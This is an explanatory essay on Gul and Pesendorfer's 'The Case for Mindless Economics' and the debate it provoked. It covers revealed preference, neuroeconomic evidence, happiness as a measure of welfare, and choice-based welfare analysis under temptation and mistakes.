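# Gul and Pesendorfer's "The Case for Mindless Economics" and the revealed-preference view of welfare

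## What is the essay about, and what was it written against?

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) is an essay on the method of economics by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economic theorists at Princeton University. They hold that economists should test their models only against people's choices, and should also use those choices to judge how well off people are. They were arguing against colleagues who wanted to use brain scans, psychological experiments and measures of happiness as well. "Mindless economics" is Gul and Pesendorfer's own name for their approach.

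The working paper is dated 13 November 2005. By January 2006 the economics site Econlib (2006) had published a response calling it a "lengthy methodological tract" aimed at psychology in economics generally and at brain research in particular. Oxford University Press published the essay in 2008 in *The Foundations of Positive and Normative Economics*, a handbook edited by the economists Andrew Caplin and Andrew Schotter. The essay makes up the first part of the book. The second part contains five replies, including one by the philosopher Daniel Hausman and "The Case for Mindful Economics" by Colin Camerer, an economist at the California Institute of Technology whose work Gul and Pesendorfer single out for criticism.

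### Revealed preference

The approach that Gul and Pesendorfer defend grew out of the difficulty of measuring feelings. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Neuroeconomics* (2005), the article that the essay attacks most directly, begins its account with William Jevons, who in 1871 doubted that anyone would ever measure human feelings directly. Economists would have to estimate feelings from their effects. But those effects were the same purchases that economists wanted to use feelings to explain, so referring to feelings added nothing to the explanation.

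Caplin (2011), in *Economic Theory and Psychological Data*, identifies two later steps. Vilfredo Pareto recognized that the logic of choice requires only a ranking of the options, not a measure of how strongly each is preferred. Then in 1938 Paul Samuelson reversed the usual approach by starting from a pattern of choices and asking which theories could account for it, in the sense that the person chooses *as if* the theory were true. Caplin calls this change technically small but "philosophically huge".

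The method needs a rule that people could break, because otherwise "she prefers whatever she picks" would fit any behavior. That rule is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a person takes x from a menu (a set of options) that also contains y, she never takes y from another menu that contains x.

Suppose a host offers slices of cake in three sizes, and two guests choose from every possible plate.

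| Plate | Ann takes | Bob takes |
|---|---|---|
| small, medium | medium | small |
| medium, large | large | medium |
| small, large | large | small |
| small, medium, large | large | medium |

Ann satisfies the axiom. Bob breaks it because he takes the medium slice from the full plate, which also holds the small one, but takes the small slice when only those two are on the plate. He can choose this way without being confused, since his rule of manners is to take the second-biggest slice. The economist Amartya Sen made this kind of case familiar. An economist could rescue the axiom by treating "the medium slice when it is the biggest" as a separate option, but if such redefinitions were always allowed, no choice could violate the axiom.

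If a person's choices from all the menus of a finite list of options are consistent, in the sense that they obey the weak axiom, she chooses as if she were maximizing a utility function, which assigns a number to each option. To prove this, say that x beats y if she takes x when only those two are on offer, and suppose that x beats y and y beats z. Faced with all three, she can't take y, since she has already taken x with y available. She can't take z either, since she has taken y with z available. So she takes x, and because z was also available, z can't beat x. The options therefore form a single ranking. If each option's utility is the number of options it beats, her choice from any menu is the option with the highest utility.

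For Ann the numbers are 2, 1 and 0, but 100, 7 and −3 would work equally well, because *Rationality in Economics* treats all functions that give the same ordering as equivalent. The size of the numbers and the gaps between them have no meaning. The numbers also don't measure feelings. Ann may love cake, or she may loathe it and eat it to please her host, but if she chooses the same slices in both cases, her utility function is the same. This is choice utility, a summary of what a person does. Later economists extended the method to gambles and to payments spread over time, and learned to estimate from choices how strongly a person dislikes risk or discounts the future.

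### Evidence from the brain

By the early 2000s several researchers thought that economists no longer had to leave the mind out. Gul and Pesendorfer quote a *New York Times* article of June 2003 in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, their slides for a talk on the same theme as the essay. In the article, the economist Aldo Rustichini calls the new approach "a revolution". They also quote a Dr. Cohen, who had scanned people's brains while they played the ultimatum game. In this game one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Most people refuse offers under two or three dollars. Cohen said that this "makes no economic sense", because something is better than nothing.

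That remark would understandably annoy a revealed-preference theorist, because the weak axiom doesn't require anyone to like money. A player who consistently chooses nothing over an insulting two dollars has a valid utility function. The refusals count against the further assumption that players care only about their own winnings.

Camerer and colleagues made the more careful case. They granted that "as if" models were sensible while the brain was a black box, but argued that several tools were now starting to reveal how it works: scanners that track blood flow, electrodes that record single neurons in animals, magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt one region, and studies of patients with brain damage. Their main complaint was that standard models describe every decision as if the person had finished deliberating. They wrote that much of what the brain does is automatic and inaccessible to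 introspection, and that emotion often steers the rest.

One experiment that Camerer and colleagues cite, by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, had people memorize a number and walk to another room, passing a table where they could choose cake or fruit salad. Of those remembering seven digits, 59 percent chose cake, compared with 37 percent of those remembering two. Neither prices nor incomes differed between the groups. Camerer and colleagues interpreted the result as a sign that self-control draws on a limited mental resource, which remembering the longer number had used up.

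Camerer and colleagues also cited brain data in support of a particular economic model. In standard models of saving, a person multiplies a benefit t days away by δ^t, where δ is a little below one. In the rival "β–δ" model, she multiplies every future benefit by a further factor β, also below one, which favors today. Suppose β = 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Then she prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, which is worth only 77 to her now. But if both payments are moved a month later, they are worth 70 and 77, and she prefers to wait for the larger one. Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people making choices of this kind. Regions tied to emotion responded more when one of the rewards was immediate, while regions tied to deliberation responded about equally whatever the delay. The balance of activity between the two predicted what people chose. This looked to Camerer and colleagues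 like the two processes that the model combines.

They thought other findings counted against standard concepts. Economists often speak of a person's rate of time preference as if it were the same for everything. But people who floss their teeth also tend to feed parking meters and arrive on time, while dieting and drug use may depend on different brain systems. This is a good point, but the best evidence for it is behavior, since an economist could observe that flossers aren't especially good dieters without using brain scans.

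Camerer and colleagues described two programs for neuroeconomics. In the incremental one, neuroscience adds variables to existing models or suggests better formulas, as in the β–δ case. In the radical one, economists ask how their field would have developed had they known about the brain from the start, and may discard its building blocks. When Gul and Pesendorfer wrote that neuroeconomics "proposes radical changes in economics", Camerer replied in *The case for mindful economics* that this was wrong and pointed to the incremental program. Gul and Pesendorfer have the stronger case here, since Camerer and his colleagues had predicted in 2005 that a radical departure "will become necessary" in the long run. Camerer also asks readers to treat those early papers as speculative grant proposals, which is fair, but it is a change of tone since 2005.

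The text of the 2005 article supports Camerer on the question of refutation. He and his colleagues wrote that brain research does less to "falsify" the theory of rational choice than to raise distinctions and questions that are new to economists. Gul and Pesendorfer were answering the stronger claim that psychological and physiological evidence refutes standard models. Some enthusiasts did make that claim, as the newspaper remarks show.

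### "True utility"

The second proposal concerned welfare, or how well off a person is. If choice utility reflects only what people do, it seems natural to ask whether what they do is good for them, and to look for a different quantity to measure their welfare.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had supplied a candidate some years earlier. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which is close to choice utility. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility. People can report it moment by moment or rate a whole episode afterward. The later ratings contain systematic errors, and a person who relies on them can prefer an option that is plainly worse than another available one.

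Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Anomalies*, put the distinction to work. (Their article came out the year after the working paper, so it is a statement of the view Gul and Pesendorfer opposed and can't have been its source.) They asked whether people choose what they will in fact enjoy most. To do that, a person has to forecast her own enjoyment at least without bias, and Kahneman and Thaler found that people don't. They describe four situations in which the forecasts go wrong:

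- The person's emotional or bodily state differs between the moment of choice and the moment of experience. Someone who shops for the week while hungry would be a case.
- The act of choosing draws attention to features that she will hardly notice later.
- She relies on a faulty memory of past experiences.
- She misjudges how she will adjust to a new life.

Kahneman and Thaler conclude that this version of the utility maximization hypothesis is false. The theorem about Ann's cake still holds, because an economist built her choice utility function out of her choices, so those choices maximize it. Whether they also maximize her pleasure is a separate question, and an economist can accept Kahneman and Thaler's findings without giving up any of Samuelson's theory. The dispute is over which quantity should be called her welfare.

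Camerer and colleagues leaned toward Kahneman's view because of laboratory research. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge had found that certain drugs and brain lesions make a rat work harder for food without making it enjoy the food more, so far as its facial expressions show, though Camerer and colleagues concede that these are a questionable gauge. Berridge proposed that "wanting" and "liking" have separate brain systems, and saw late-stage addiction as wanting without liking. If wanting and liking also differ in people, giving people what they choose may not make them better off. "Presumably welfare should be based on 'liking'", Camerer and colleagues wrote, adding that economists would then need another way to measure welfare that avoided "an oppressive paternalism".

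Some economists doubted choice as a guide to welfare without trying to measure pleasure. Gul and Pesendorfer's slides also quote Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, whose 2001 work on addiction models people whose plans conflict with what they later do. Gruber and Kőszegi concluded that the usual argument for leaving people alone fails in such cases, and that a benevolent planner would want to intervene even when nobody harms anyone else.

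### What Gul and Pesendorfer hold

Gul and Pesendorfer use "neuroeconomics" very broadly, as a name for the two proposals together. According to an abstract for the electronic edition of *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), the term "does not directly refer to neuroscience". On their slides, they apply it to a model by Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in which people compare what they get with what they expected to get. The model uses no brain scans, but it is included because Kőszegi and Rabin treat the sting of a loss as a real sensation and want psychological principles to determine which losses count. Camerer objects that the label lumps together people who disagree with each other, and that many behavioral economists, perhaps most, doubt that they need to know much about the brain. He is right, and it helps to read "neuroeconomics" in the essay as "the two proposals".

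Gul and Pesendorfer accept some uses of psychology in economics. Their example of good practice is a 1979 paper by David Kreps on the wish to keep one's options open. Someone who holds a lottery ticket, for example, will want an expensive car if she wins and will want to buy nothing if she loses. Today she would rather keep both possibilities open than commit to either, even though she will end up using only one. Kreps turned this psychology into conditions on which menus a person picks, such as that she never ranks a menu below a smaller one contained in it. Anyone can check such a condition by observing her choices. Gul and Pesendorfer reject research that "appeals directly to the neuroscience evidence to reject standard economic models", in a sentence quoted in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015).

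Gul and Pesendorfer argue, first, that standard economic models contain no assumptions about the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. Such evidence may inspire a new model, but they think economists should test that model on the choices it predicts. Second, they argue that welfare, as economists use the word, is what a person would choose for herself. That is "a definition, not a theory", according to the slides, so no finding about happiness could disprove it. An opponent could only offer a different definition, and Gul and Pesendorfer think neuroeconomics has none.

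## Why do they define welfare by choice, and leave out brains and happiness?

### Can evidence about the brain refute an economic model?

For Gul and Pesendorfer, an economic model describes what people choose and how their choices shift when prices, incomes or information change. It contains no claim about how people arrive at those choices, so a brain scan can't contradict it.

Suppose, though, that neuroscience leads an economist to propose a new model. If the new model predicts different choices from the old one, economists can test it by watching what people choose. If it predicts the same choices, Gul and Pesendorfer call the change "vacuous". Either way, the neuroscience has no further role, because, in words that Noahpinion quotes, "the testable implications of a theory are its content". In the β–δ model of impatience, for example, the brain scans might give an economist the idea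 of adding β, but her reason to believe in it has to be that people choose more patiently when both payments are in the future.

Gul and Pesendorfer say that a person's coefficient of risk aversion, a measure of how strongly she avoids gambles, "cannot be identified through a physiological examination". An economist infers it from her choices, such as whether she takes $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100.

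The reasoning is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the premise that economic models are only about choices. Camerer replies that this is a definition of economics, not evidence for anything, and that "there is no debating a definition". His own definition covers whatever influences important choices, which includes the brain. Harrison and Ross (2010), in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, instead read the essay as making a claim about economists' practice, namely that most economists look for generalizations about incentives and opportunities, and that these generalizations hold whatever goes on in people's heads. That claim is more worth debating than a definition because it could turn out to be false.

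### What brain data have predicted

Camerer doubts that past choices are enough even for economists' own purposes. A company launching a new gadget and a regulator deciding whether to allow a genetically engineered food both need to know how many people will buy the product, but nobody has yet had the chance to choose it. Sales records for older products help less the more the new one differs from them. He calls it "conceivable" that brain data would improve such forecasts. Past choices do leave this gap, but that is not evidence that brain data would fill it.

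He has a better case in a study of ambiguity aversion. People who are averse to ambiguity would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn whose mixture they don't know. Hsu, Bhatt, Adolphs, Tranel and Camerer (2005) used each subject's choices for money to estimate their aversion as a single number. They also scanned people's brains and found that the less averse had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Extending that trend to zero activity predicted a value of .85 for patients with lesions there. The estimate from such patients' own choices was .82.

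Gul and Pesendorfer had written that Camerer and his coauthors "have no example of observing a choice parameter" through brain imaging. Camerer points out that the ambiguity study was already in press when the essay began to circulate, and that he and his coauthors had cited it in a 2004 article, though he concedes that the article didn't discuss the link between the scans and the parameter. So Gul and Pesendorfer were wrong about the example. The study weakens their argument less, because the researchers got the scale of the parameter from choices and checked their prediction against choices, using the scans only for the step in between. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept all of this and say that the scans served as inspiration.

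This evidence weakens the narrower claim about physiological examinations. Once researchers have matched brain activity to choices in one group, examining a different group does tell them something about its attitude to ambiguity. Camerer says that in decades of research on the subject, nobody had thought of testing these patients until the scans pointed to that region. Still, this is one close match for one kind of lesion. Another study he cites, by Brian Knutson and colleagues, found that adding brain activity to people's stated preferences improved predictions of what they bought, but only "modestly". Harrison and Ross complain that Knutson's team announced, on the basis of 26 subjects, that economists had been modeling consumers wrongly.

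Some of Camerer's examples are about saving time. In one game, a player who knows some fact sends a message about it to another player, and may profit by lying. Inexperienced players are more honest than the theory predicts. They may feel guilty about lying, or they may find it hard to work out how much to lie. Camerer and two colleagues tracked where players looked and how much their pupils widened, which happens with mental effort and arousal. A player who feels guilty should look at what the other player stands to get, but one who is struggling to work out how much to lie needn't. The results tentatively suggested that players were struggling. Camerer grants that a long series of ordinary choice experiments could also have separated the two explanations, but measuring pupils costs almost nothing and is quicker. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is about what could refute a model, so it doesn't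 count against measuring pupils to save time.

On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives an example where more data on choices wouldn't help. In finance theory, a share's price p equals E[mx], the expected value of what the share will pay (x) weighted by how much investors will value an extra dollar when it pays (m). Because prices combine the two, nobody can tell from a slump in prices alone whether investors have become more afraid of risk or unreasonably pessimistic about what shares will pay. Economists could ask investors what they expect. If the answers also predicted later prices, people who ignored them because they aren't choices would miss a chance to make money.

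Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that economists may use a survey that predicts prices, because it predicts what people buy and sell. That seems right, but then the rule against non-choice data excludes very little.

### Minds, machines and markets

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject the premise, which they split into a claim about evidence and a claim about content. On evidence, they answer that other sciences have kept adding to what they can observe, as biologists did with better microscopes, and they see no reason for economists to stop at choices. On content, they compare economists to archaeologists, who dig up broken pots but theorize about how people lived. Even if choices were the only evidence economists ever had, their theories could still be about what people want and believe. When Franz leaves his office for Starbucks, the explanation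 is that he wants coffee and believes he can get it there but not in the office. Dietrich and List hold that such wants and beliefs are as real as electrons, which physicists also know only through their effects.

An economist who treats Franz's wants as a mere summary of his behavior can, at least for a while, make the same predictions as one who thinks the wants are real. It's less clear why she should trust those predictions when the office buys a coffee machine. His old trips to Starbucks give her no particular reason to expect anything about the new machine, unless she thinks they came from a real desire for coffee. This is Camerer's problem of the new product again, and here she can solve it without brain scans by treating the desire as real.

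Dietrich and List side with Gul and Pesendorfer against the most radical neuroeconomists, who would replace beliefs and preferences with descriptions of brain processes. Dietrich and List think that minds and brains belong to different levels of explanation, and that economics belongs at the level of minds. On this view, Gul and Pesendorfer had good reasons to leave brains out of economics but mistook them for reasons to leave out minds as well.

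Schipper (2010), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that economists already use evidence other than choices. He imagines a black box that selects x when offered x and y. If welfare is defined by choice, whatever is in the box is better off with x. Then someone opens the box and finds a machine. Most economists would stop saying that it is better off with x, although its choice hasn't changed. So their judgment must have relied on something besides the choice, namely the assumption that the chooser was human.

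Further choices might not have exposed the machine. Schipper tells of an economist, Bob, who wants to make sure that Ann is human before he proposes to her. He offers her a bet that pays 100 dollars if no odd number is the sum of two even ones. An educated human sees at once that she should take it, while a machine that checks the numbers one by one never finishes and so never accepts. But a cruder machine that accepts every bet would also pass, and Bob would need a different bet to catch it. He can't rule out every machine this way, because for any finite set of menus, a machine with a list of Ann's choices can copy them all.

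Schipper also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of axioms. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will ever stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. The theorem is less of a problem for choice data than it sounds, because it holds even if the procedure can read the machine's whole program, and the difficulty arises only with machines that may never give an answer. The black-box story is the better argument. Gul and Pesendorfer can answer that their definition ranks options for beings who have a welfare, and that economists settle beforehand who those beings are, but this means that economists settle it with something other than choices.

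The best support for leaving minds out comes from two of the essay's critics, Harrison and Ross. They call a general ban on processes inside the skull "mere prejudice", since Gul and Pesendorfer allow interest rates into their models, and interest rates summarize a process too. But Harrison and Ross also describe an investor who has to decide how often to trade. She trusts her broker at first and trades too much, then too little. She notices that people in her position are doing better, and ends up close to the rate an economist would have recommended. Other investors reach that rate in different ways. A psychologist who followed one of them for years could predict that person better than the economist could, but would do worse at predicting investors in general.

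They also cite simulations by Gode and Sunder in which artificial traders bid at random, except that no seller takes less than her cost and no buyer pays more than the good is worth to her. These markets were about as efficient as markets with human traders, so the efficiency came from the rules and depended little on the traders' thinking.

How often psychology washes out like this is an empirical question, and Harrison and Ross's main complaint is that Gul and Pesendorfer write as if they knew the answer in advance. Research on how people discount the future has rejected both extremes, the one where individual psychology is pure noise and the one where everybody has the same bias. The models that do best let people differ. (In these models steady discounting is usually more common than the kind that favors today, which is awkward for enthusiasts of β.)

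Ross (2022), in *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, is harsher, calling the essay "isolationist bluster" and saying he knows of no prominent economic theorist who fully agreed with it in print. Gul and Pesendorfer's doubts about the value of neuroscience have held up better. Camerer admitted that the case for neuroeconomics was "mostly based on promise", and Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion ten years after the working paper, couldn't think of much that neuroscience had yet contributed to economics.

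### Welfare as what a person would choose

For Gul and Pesendorfer, option x is better for a person than option y if and only if she would choose x over y, given the opportunity. Schipper quotes them as saying that welfare is "synonymous with choice behavior". The word "would" extends the definition to choices that nobody has offered her. If a tenant would take a smaller flat at a lower rent, then she would be better off with it, even if no landlord has one to let. The "only if" means that nothing besides choice counts, so the smaller flat is still better for her even if she turns out to be gloomier in it.

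Economists mostly use the notion of welfare to judge institutions, and Gul and Pesendorfer want the definition for that purpose, though it looks perverse as an account of a good life. Suppose that a tenant and a landlord would both sign a lease that the law forbids. This is a prediction about behavior, and under the definition it also proves that both would gain. The economist needs no other facts and no opinion on what tenants ought to want. Dietrich and List describe the result as a very thin kind of welfare economics, though, because economists can judge only whether a change would suit one person better, by her own choices, without suiting anybody else worse.

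Gul and Pesendorfer think that welfare analysis in neuroeconomics is a different activity from their own, despite the shared name. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they call it "a form of social activism" because it involves advising a person to change her preferences or advising someone in authority to intervene on her behalf. They compare it to therapy, which may try to improve what a patient wants, whereas they think economists should take people's wants as given.

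Camerer quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's charge that neuroeconomics is "therapeutic in its ambitions" and answers, "This is wrong." They had also written that neuroeconomists plan to enlist the state as a kind of benign therapist that may sometimes conceal facts. He calls that false, especially the part about concealment. He says the state was trying to enlist him, since the US Federal Trade Commission had invited several behavioral economists to a conference in April 2007 to hear how their work might inform regulation. He also doesn't think that more mistakes must mean more regulation, because markets can sometimes supply the advice or restraint that people need.

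"Therapy" is a poor description of helping people get what they already want, which is the part of the program Camerer defends. He would prefer to identify a person's mistakes from her own choices wherever possible. The label fits better when someone wants to replace a person's ranking of her options with a measure of her pleasure. Camerer and his coauthors leaned toward this in a 2005 article when they suggested basing welfare on "liking", although he now says they only proposed exploring the idea.

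### Happiness as the alternative

Happiness is the rival definition of welfare that Gul and Pesendorfer most need to answer, and they called a follow-up article *Welfare without Happiness* (2007). Kahneman and Thaler had shown that people forecast their own enjoyment badly. That finding supports a new measure of welfare only if enjoyment is what people aim for when they choose. If it is, a person who misjudges what she will enjoy has failed by her own standard, and a record of her experiences can reveal the failure when her choices can't. If she also wanted something else, the finding shows only that she forecasts enjoyment badly.

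Daniel Benjamin and colleagues examined that missing step in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010). They gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options, such as a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. Respondents said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers usually agreed, but there were systematic exceptions. Considerations such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life and social status helped explain the choices even after the researchers allowed for predicted happiness. Bad forecasting can't account for the exceptions, because these people were departing from their own forecasts. The choices were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show what the same people would do with a real job offer, but it suggests that happiness is a large part of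 what people want and not the whole.

Miles Kimball and Robert Willis build a theory on much the same idea in *Utility and Happiness*. They divide happiness into a short-run part, which responds to news about how one's life is going, and a long-run mood, which people value alongside health or entertainment. On this theory, a woman who gets a promotion may be elated for a month and then feel much as she did before. An economist can infer from her elation that she wanted the promotion. The elation fades because the promotion is no longer news, so its fading doesn't show that the promotion has stopped being good for her.

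The philosopher Hausman (2010) also argues that economists should not build on happiness, because the notion is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. He rejects the version associated with Kahneman, in which welfare is the sum of a person's momentary pleasures. Someone who spends a year nursing a dying parent has a low total for that year, and may well be right not to regret it. Hausman concludes that economists would do better to keep using preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare.

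This supports Gul and Pesendorfer's view less than it seems to. If welfare is defined as what a person would choose, her choices can't mismeasure it in the way a thermometer can misread the temperature. But their definition also hides a value judgement. If "welfare" is only short for "what she would choose", nobody can object to the word, but nothing follows about what a government has reason to do for her. If the word keeps its ordinary sense, in which raising someone's welfare is a reason to adopt a policy, then the definition includes the claim that people are better off with what they choose. That claim may be a good working rule for economists, but it is a moral claim and it could be false.

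Noah Smith makes a similar complaint on his blog, Noahpinion, that any criterion of welfare is a matter of opinion, including Gul and Pesendorfer's. The complaint is sound, but his argument for it doesn't apply to them. He argues that choices don't settle how to add up the welfare of different people, but Gul and Pesendorfer define welfare only for one person at a time.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people. For example, nobody chooses whether to be born with a sister. Let u(x, s) be the utility a woman gets from purchases x in situation s, where s is either having a sister or not having one. Her purchases in each situation show how she ranks the things she can buy, but u(x, s) + f(s) predicts the same purchases whatever numbers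 f assigns to the two situations. Depending on f, having a sister could make her much better off or much worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer can say that the answer depends on which life she would choose if she could, but she will never face that choice, so anyone who wants to know will have to ask her.

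## Can choice define welfare when people make mistakes?

### The tourist and the taxi

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give an example against the view that people are better off with whatever they choose. An American visiting London looks left before crossing a street, as she would at home, sees no traffic and steps in front of a taxi coming from her right. She chose to step out rather than wait, but nobody thinks she wanted to be hit.

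Gul and Pesendorfer don't think so either. They answer that crossing only when the road is clear may not have been among her options, because it "violates a subjective constraint on the set of feasible strategies". To follow that strategy she would have had to notice the taxi, and her habits kept her from doing so. If so, an economist can't infer from her step how she ranks being hit against being safe.

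Camerer complains that this strains the word "feasible", because the tourist could easily have turned her head. The word would fit if a neck brace had prevented her. He prefers the psychologists' term, a Stroop mistake. In the task John Stroop introduced in 1935, people name the color of a word's ink as fast as they can. When the word "green" appears in black ink, many blurt out "green" and then correct themselves. The practiced response is wrong, and suppressing it takes effort. People get better at such tasks with repetition and worse when they are tired or distracted, so Camerer predicts that Americans talking on the phone will look the wrong way more often. A simple list of feasible strategies doesn't explain why the tourist should have more options after a week in London, or fewer when she is distracted by a phone call.

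Gul and Pesendorfer could let the constraint vary with practice and distraction, which an economist can observe without a brain scanner. Camerer himself says that their phrase is on the right track. For predicting accidents, the disagreement is therefore mostly about vocabulary, but it matters more for welfare. An economist who sees only the tourist's step into the road could explain it by a constraint or by a wish to be hit. He chooses the constraint because he already knows what tourists want. Her careful crossings in Boston would support this explanation, but only if he assumes that she wants the same things in London.

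Hausman replies to Gul and Pesendorfer that a bystander who held the tourist back would have made things better. They can agree if she would choose to be held back, because their definition then counts her as better off. But at the curb she believes the road is clear, so she would probably refuse if the bystander offered to hold her arm. She would accept only if she knew about the taxi. The definition therefore gives the right answer only if it refers to what she would choose with better information, and then somebody has to decide which information counts.

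### Choosing what to be tempted by

The tourist doesn't know that she is about to make a mistake. A person on a diet often does, and Gul and Pesendorfer had published a model of people like her in 2001. It deals with choices between menus, such as whether to shop at a store that sells only apples or at one that also sells candy. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

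Here u(x) is what option x is worth to her when nothing else is on offer, and v(x) is how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest u + v from any menu. The last term subtracts the v of the most tempting option on the menu. If she picks that option, the two v terms cancel and she gets its u. Otherwise, she gets the u of what she picked minus the disutility of self-control.

Suppose that u(apple) = 5, v(apple) = 0 and u(candy) = 3.

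| | Mild temptation: v(candy) = 1 | Strong temptation: v(candy) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v for the apple | 5 | 5 |
| u + v for the candy | 4 | 7 |
| She picks | apple | candy |
| Value of the menu with both | 5 − 1 = 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Value of the apple alone | 5 | 5 |

Under mild temptation she eats the apple whether or not there is candy, but resisting the candy lowers her utility by one unit. An economist who watched only what she ate would miss this, because someone who doesn't like candy also eats the apple. He can detect it by offering her a choice of menus. If she picks the store without candy, or pays to keep candy out of the house, she reveals that having the option makes her worse off. People who only want to keep their options open, like the ones in Kreps's model, would never do that. The economist can then distinguish mild from strong temptation by offering her a choice between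 a menu with both foods and one with only candy. Under mild temptation she prefers the menu with both (4 against 3), while under strong temptation she is indifferent because she will eat the candy either way.

The temptation model is Gul and Pesendorfer's best answer to economists who think that self-control problems discredit choice as a guide to welfare. In the β–δ model of impatience, an economist has to decide whether to side with the person when she makes a plan or when she later breaks it. In the temptation model, the person has a single ranking of menus. If she would choose a store without candy over one with it, an economist can conclude from that choice, without measuring her pleasure, that she is better off without candy.

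She does have to foresee the temptation. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, cite an experiment in which Louis Giordano and colleagues offered long-term heroin addicts a future dose of a heroin substitute for money. All the addicts were buying for the same future situation, but those who had no craving when they chose paid significantly less than those who did. If experienced addicts misjudge a craving they have had many times, a sixteen-year-old who has never smoked will probably misjudge it too, so her choice of menu may be as mistaken as her later choice of a cigarette.

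### What choices between menus leave out

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices can fail to reveal welfare even when people have perfect foresight. A woman might be happier with no candy in the house but never throw it out, because that would mean admitting that she is too weak to resist it. Offered a choice between a menu with only an apple and one that also includes candy, she takes the one with candy. Gul and Pesendorfer's model implies that she can't be better off with the apple alone, although she would be delighted if her flatmate got rid of the candy without asking. The model excludes her case by assumption, and her choices can't test that assumption because they are identical to those of someone who enjoys candy and feels no temptation.

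Their argument about having a sister also applies to menus, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any menu being best for the person. In their most extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful early death, but her choices still fit a utility function that makes her best off when death is her only option.

Letting her choose between the menus doesn't solve the problem, because that choice is itself made from a menu, and a woman who picks the apple-only store over the other has still turned down candy. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, illustrate this with Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. She secretly hopes that someone will take the decision away from her and give her all the money. If that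 person asks whether she would like that, she says no, because then she would be responsible again. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding more stages, such as menus of menus, doesn't help.

So choices between menus show what makes a person better off only if she doesn't mind doing the choosing. That is often a fair assumption for apples and candy. Kőszegi and Rabin think that the traditional methods are good enough in many cases, and that common sense is enough to settle the death example. But common sense isn't choice data, and it helps less in Norma's case. Kőszegi and Rabin also mention evidence that most people would rather take $11 and give a stranger $25 than have both get $10. This could be because they aren't envious, but it could equally be that many of them would have been happier if someone had imposed the equal split, but weren't willing to hurt the stranger to get it.

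Bernheim and colleagues measured the difference in an online experiment that 2,800 people completed in 2021, 2,365 of whom are included in the main analysis. Participants divided small sums with a partner, making choices such as $2 each or $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. In another part of the experiment, a computer imposed the same divisions. Participants rated the guilt, pride, fairness, unfairness, financial satisfaction, happiness and overall satisfaction that went with each outcome. The researchers then used participants' choices to estimate how much weight they gave each rating, and converted the results into dollars.

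On average, a selfish division was worth $1.03 more to people when the computer imposed it than when they had to choose it themselves. For the more equal divisions, the difference was $0.37. An official who relied on their choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain when he imposes equality. When participants could see which alternative the computer had rejected, the difference for the more equal divisions fell to $0.17, which could be due to chance, but for the selfish ones it was still $0.76.

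The experiment also tested choices between menus. Some participants could take a payment to skip the division, in which case the partner never heard about it. Economists have used such offers to estimate how much people value facing a decision. By that method, the chance to choose between $2 each and $4 for oneself was worth $4.11, but the estimate from the ratings was $5.01. Taking the payment to skip the division made people feel worse than receiving the same money from the computer, and having that option also made sharing less enjoyable. These effects push the estimate from the offers in opposite directions, and the second was larger in this game. In one of the three games tested this way, the two methods gave almost the same answer.

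Gul and Pesendorfer wouldn't accept ratings as evidence about welfare, and the dollar figures do depend on people using the guilt scale in the same way no matter who made the decision. The researchers could check this only indirectly. Weights estimated from the skipping game predicted choices in the ordinary division game well, and people who rated before choosing gave ratings similar to those of people who rated afterward. The stakes were also tiny, although people in separate surveys said that unpleasant feelings made them avoid important decisions about their money, health and careers. The results don't support happiness as the measure of welfare either, because guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction helped to predict choices even after the researchers controlled for happiness and overall satisfaction.

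### Which choices should count?

Bernheim (2008) observes in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that most proposals for judging welfare when people choose inconsistently equate welfare with well-being. He and Rangel wanted to keep choice as the standard without requiring it to rank every pair of options. Under their criterion, x is better for a person than y if she sometimes chooses x when y is available and never chooses y when x is available. This reproduces the ordinary ranking for someone who obeys the weak axiom, but leaves some pairs unranked for anyone else.

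Retirement saving is a common example. Suppose a worker can put 5 percent of her pay into a pension. She stays in if her employer enrolls her automatically, but stays out if she has to sign up. She has then chosen saving over not saving in one case and not saving over saving in the other, so the criterion doesn't rank the two. It can still rule out some policies. If she never puts in half her pay when she could put in 5 percent, whatever the default, then 5 percent is better for her than half. But her employer has to set a default, and the criterion can't settle which one is better for her.

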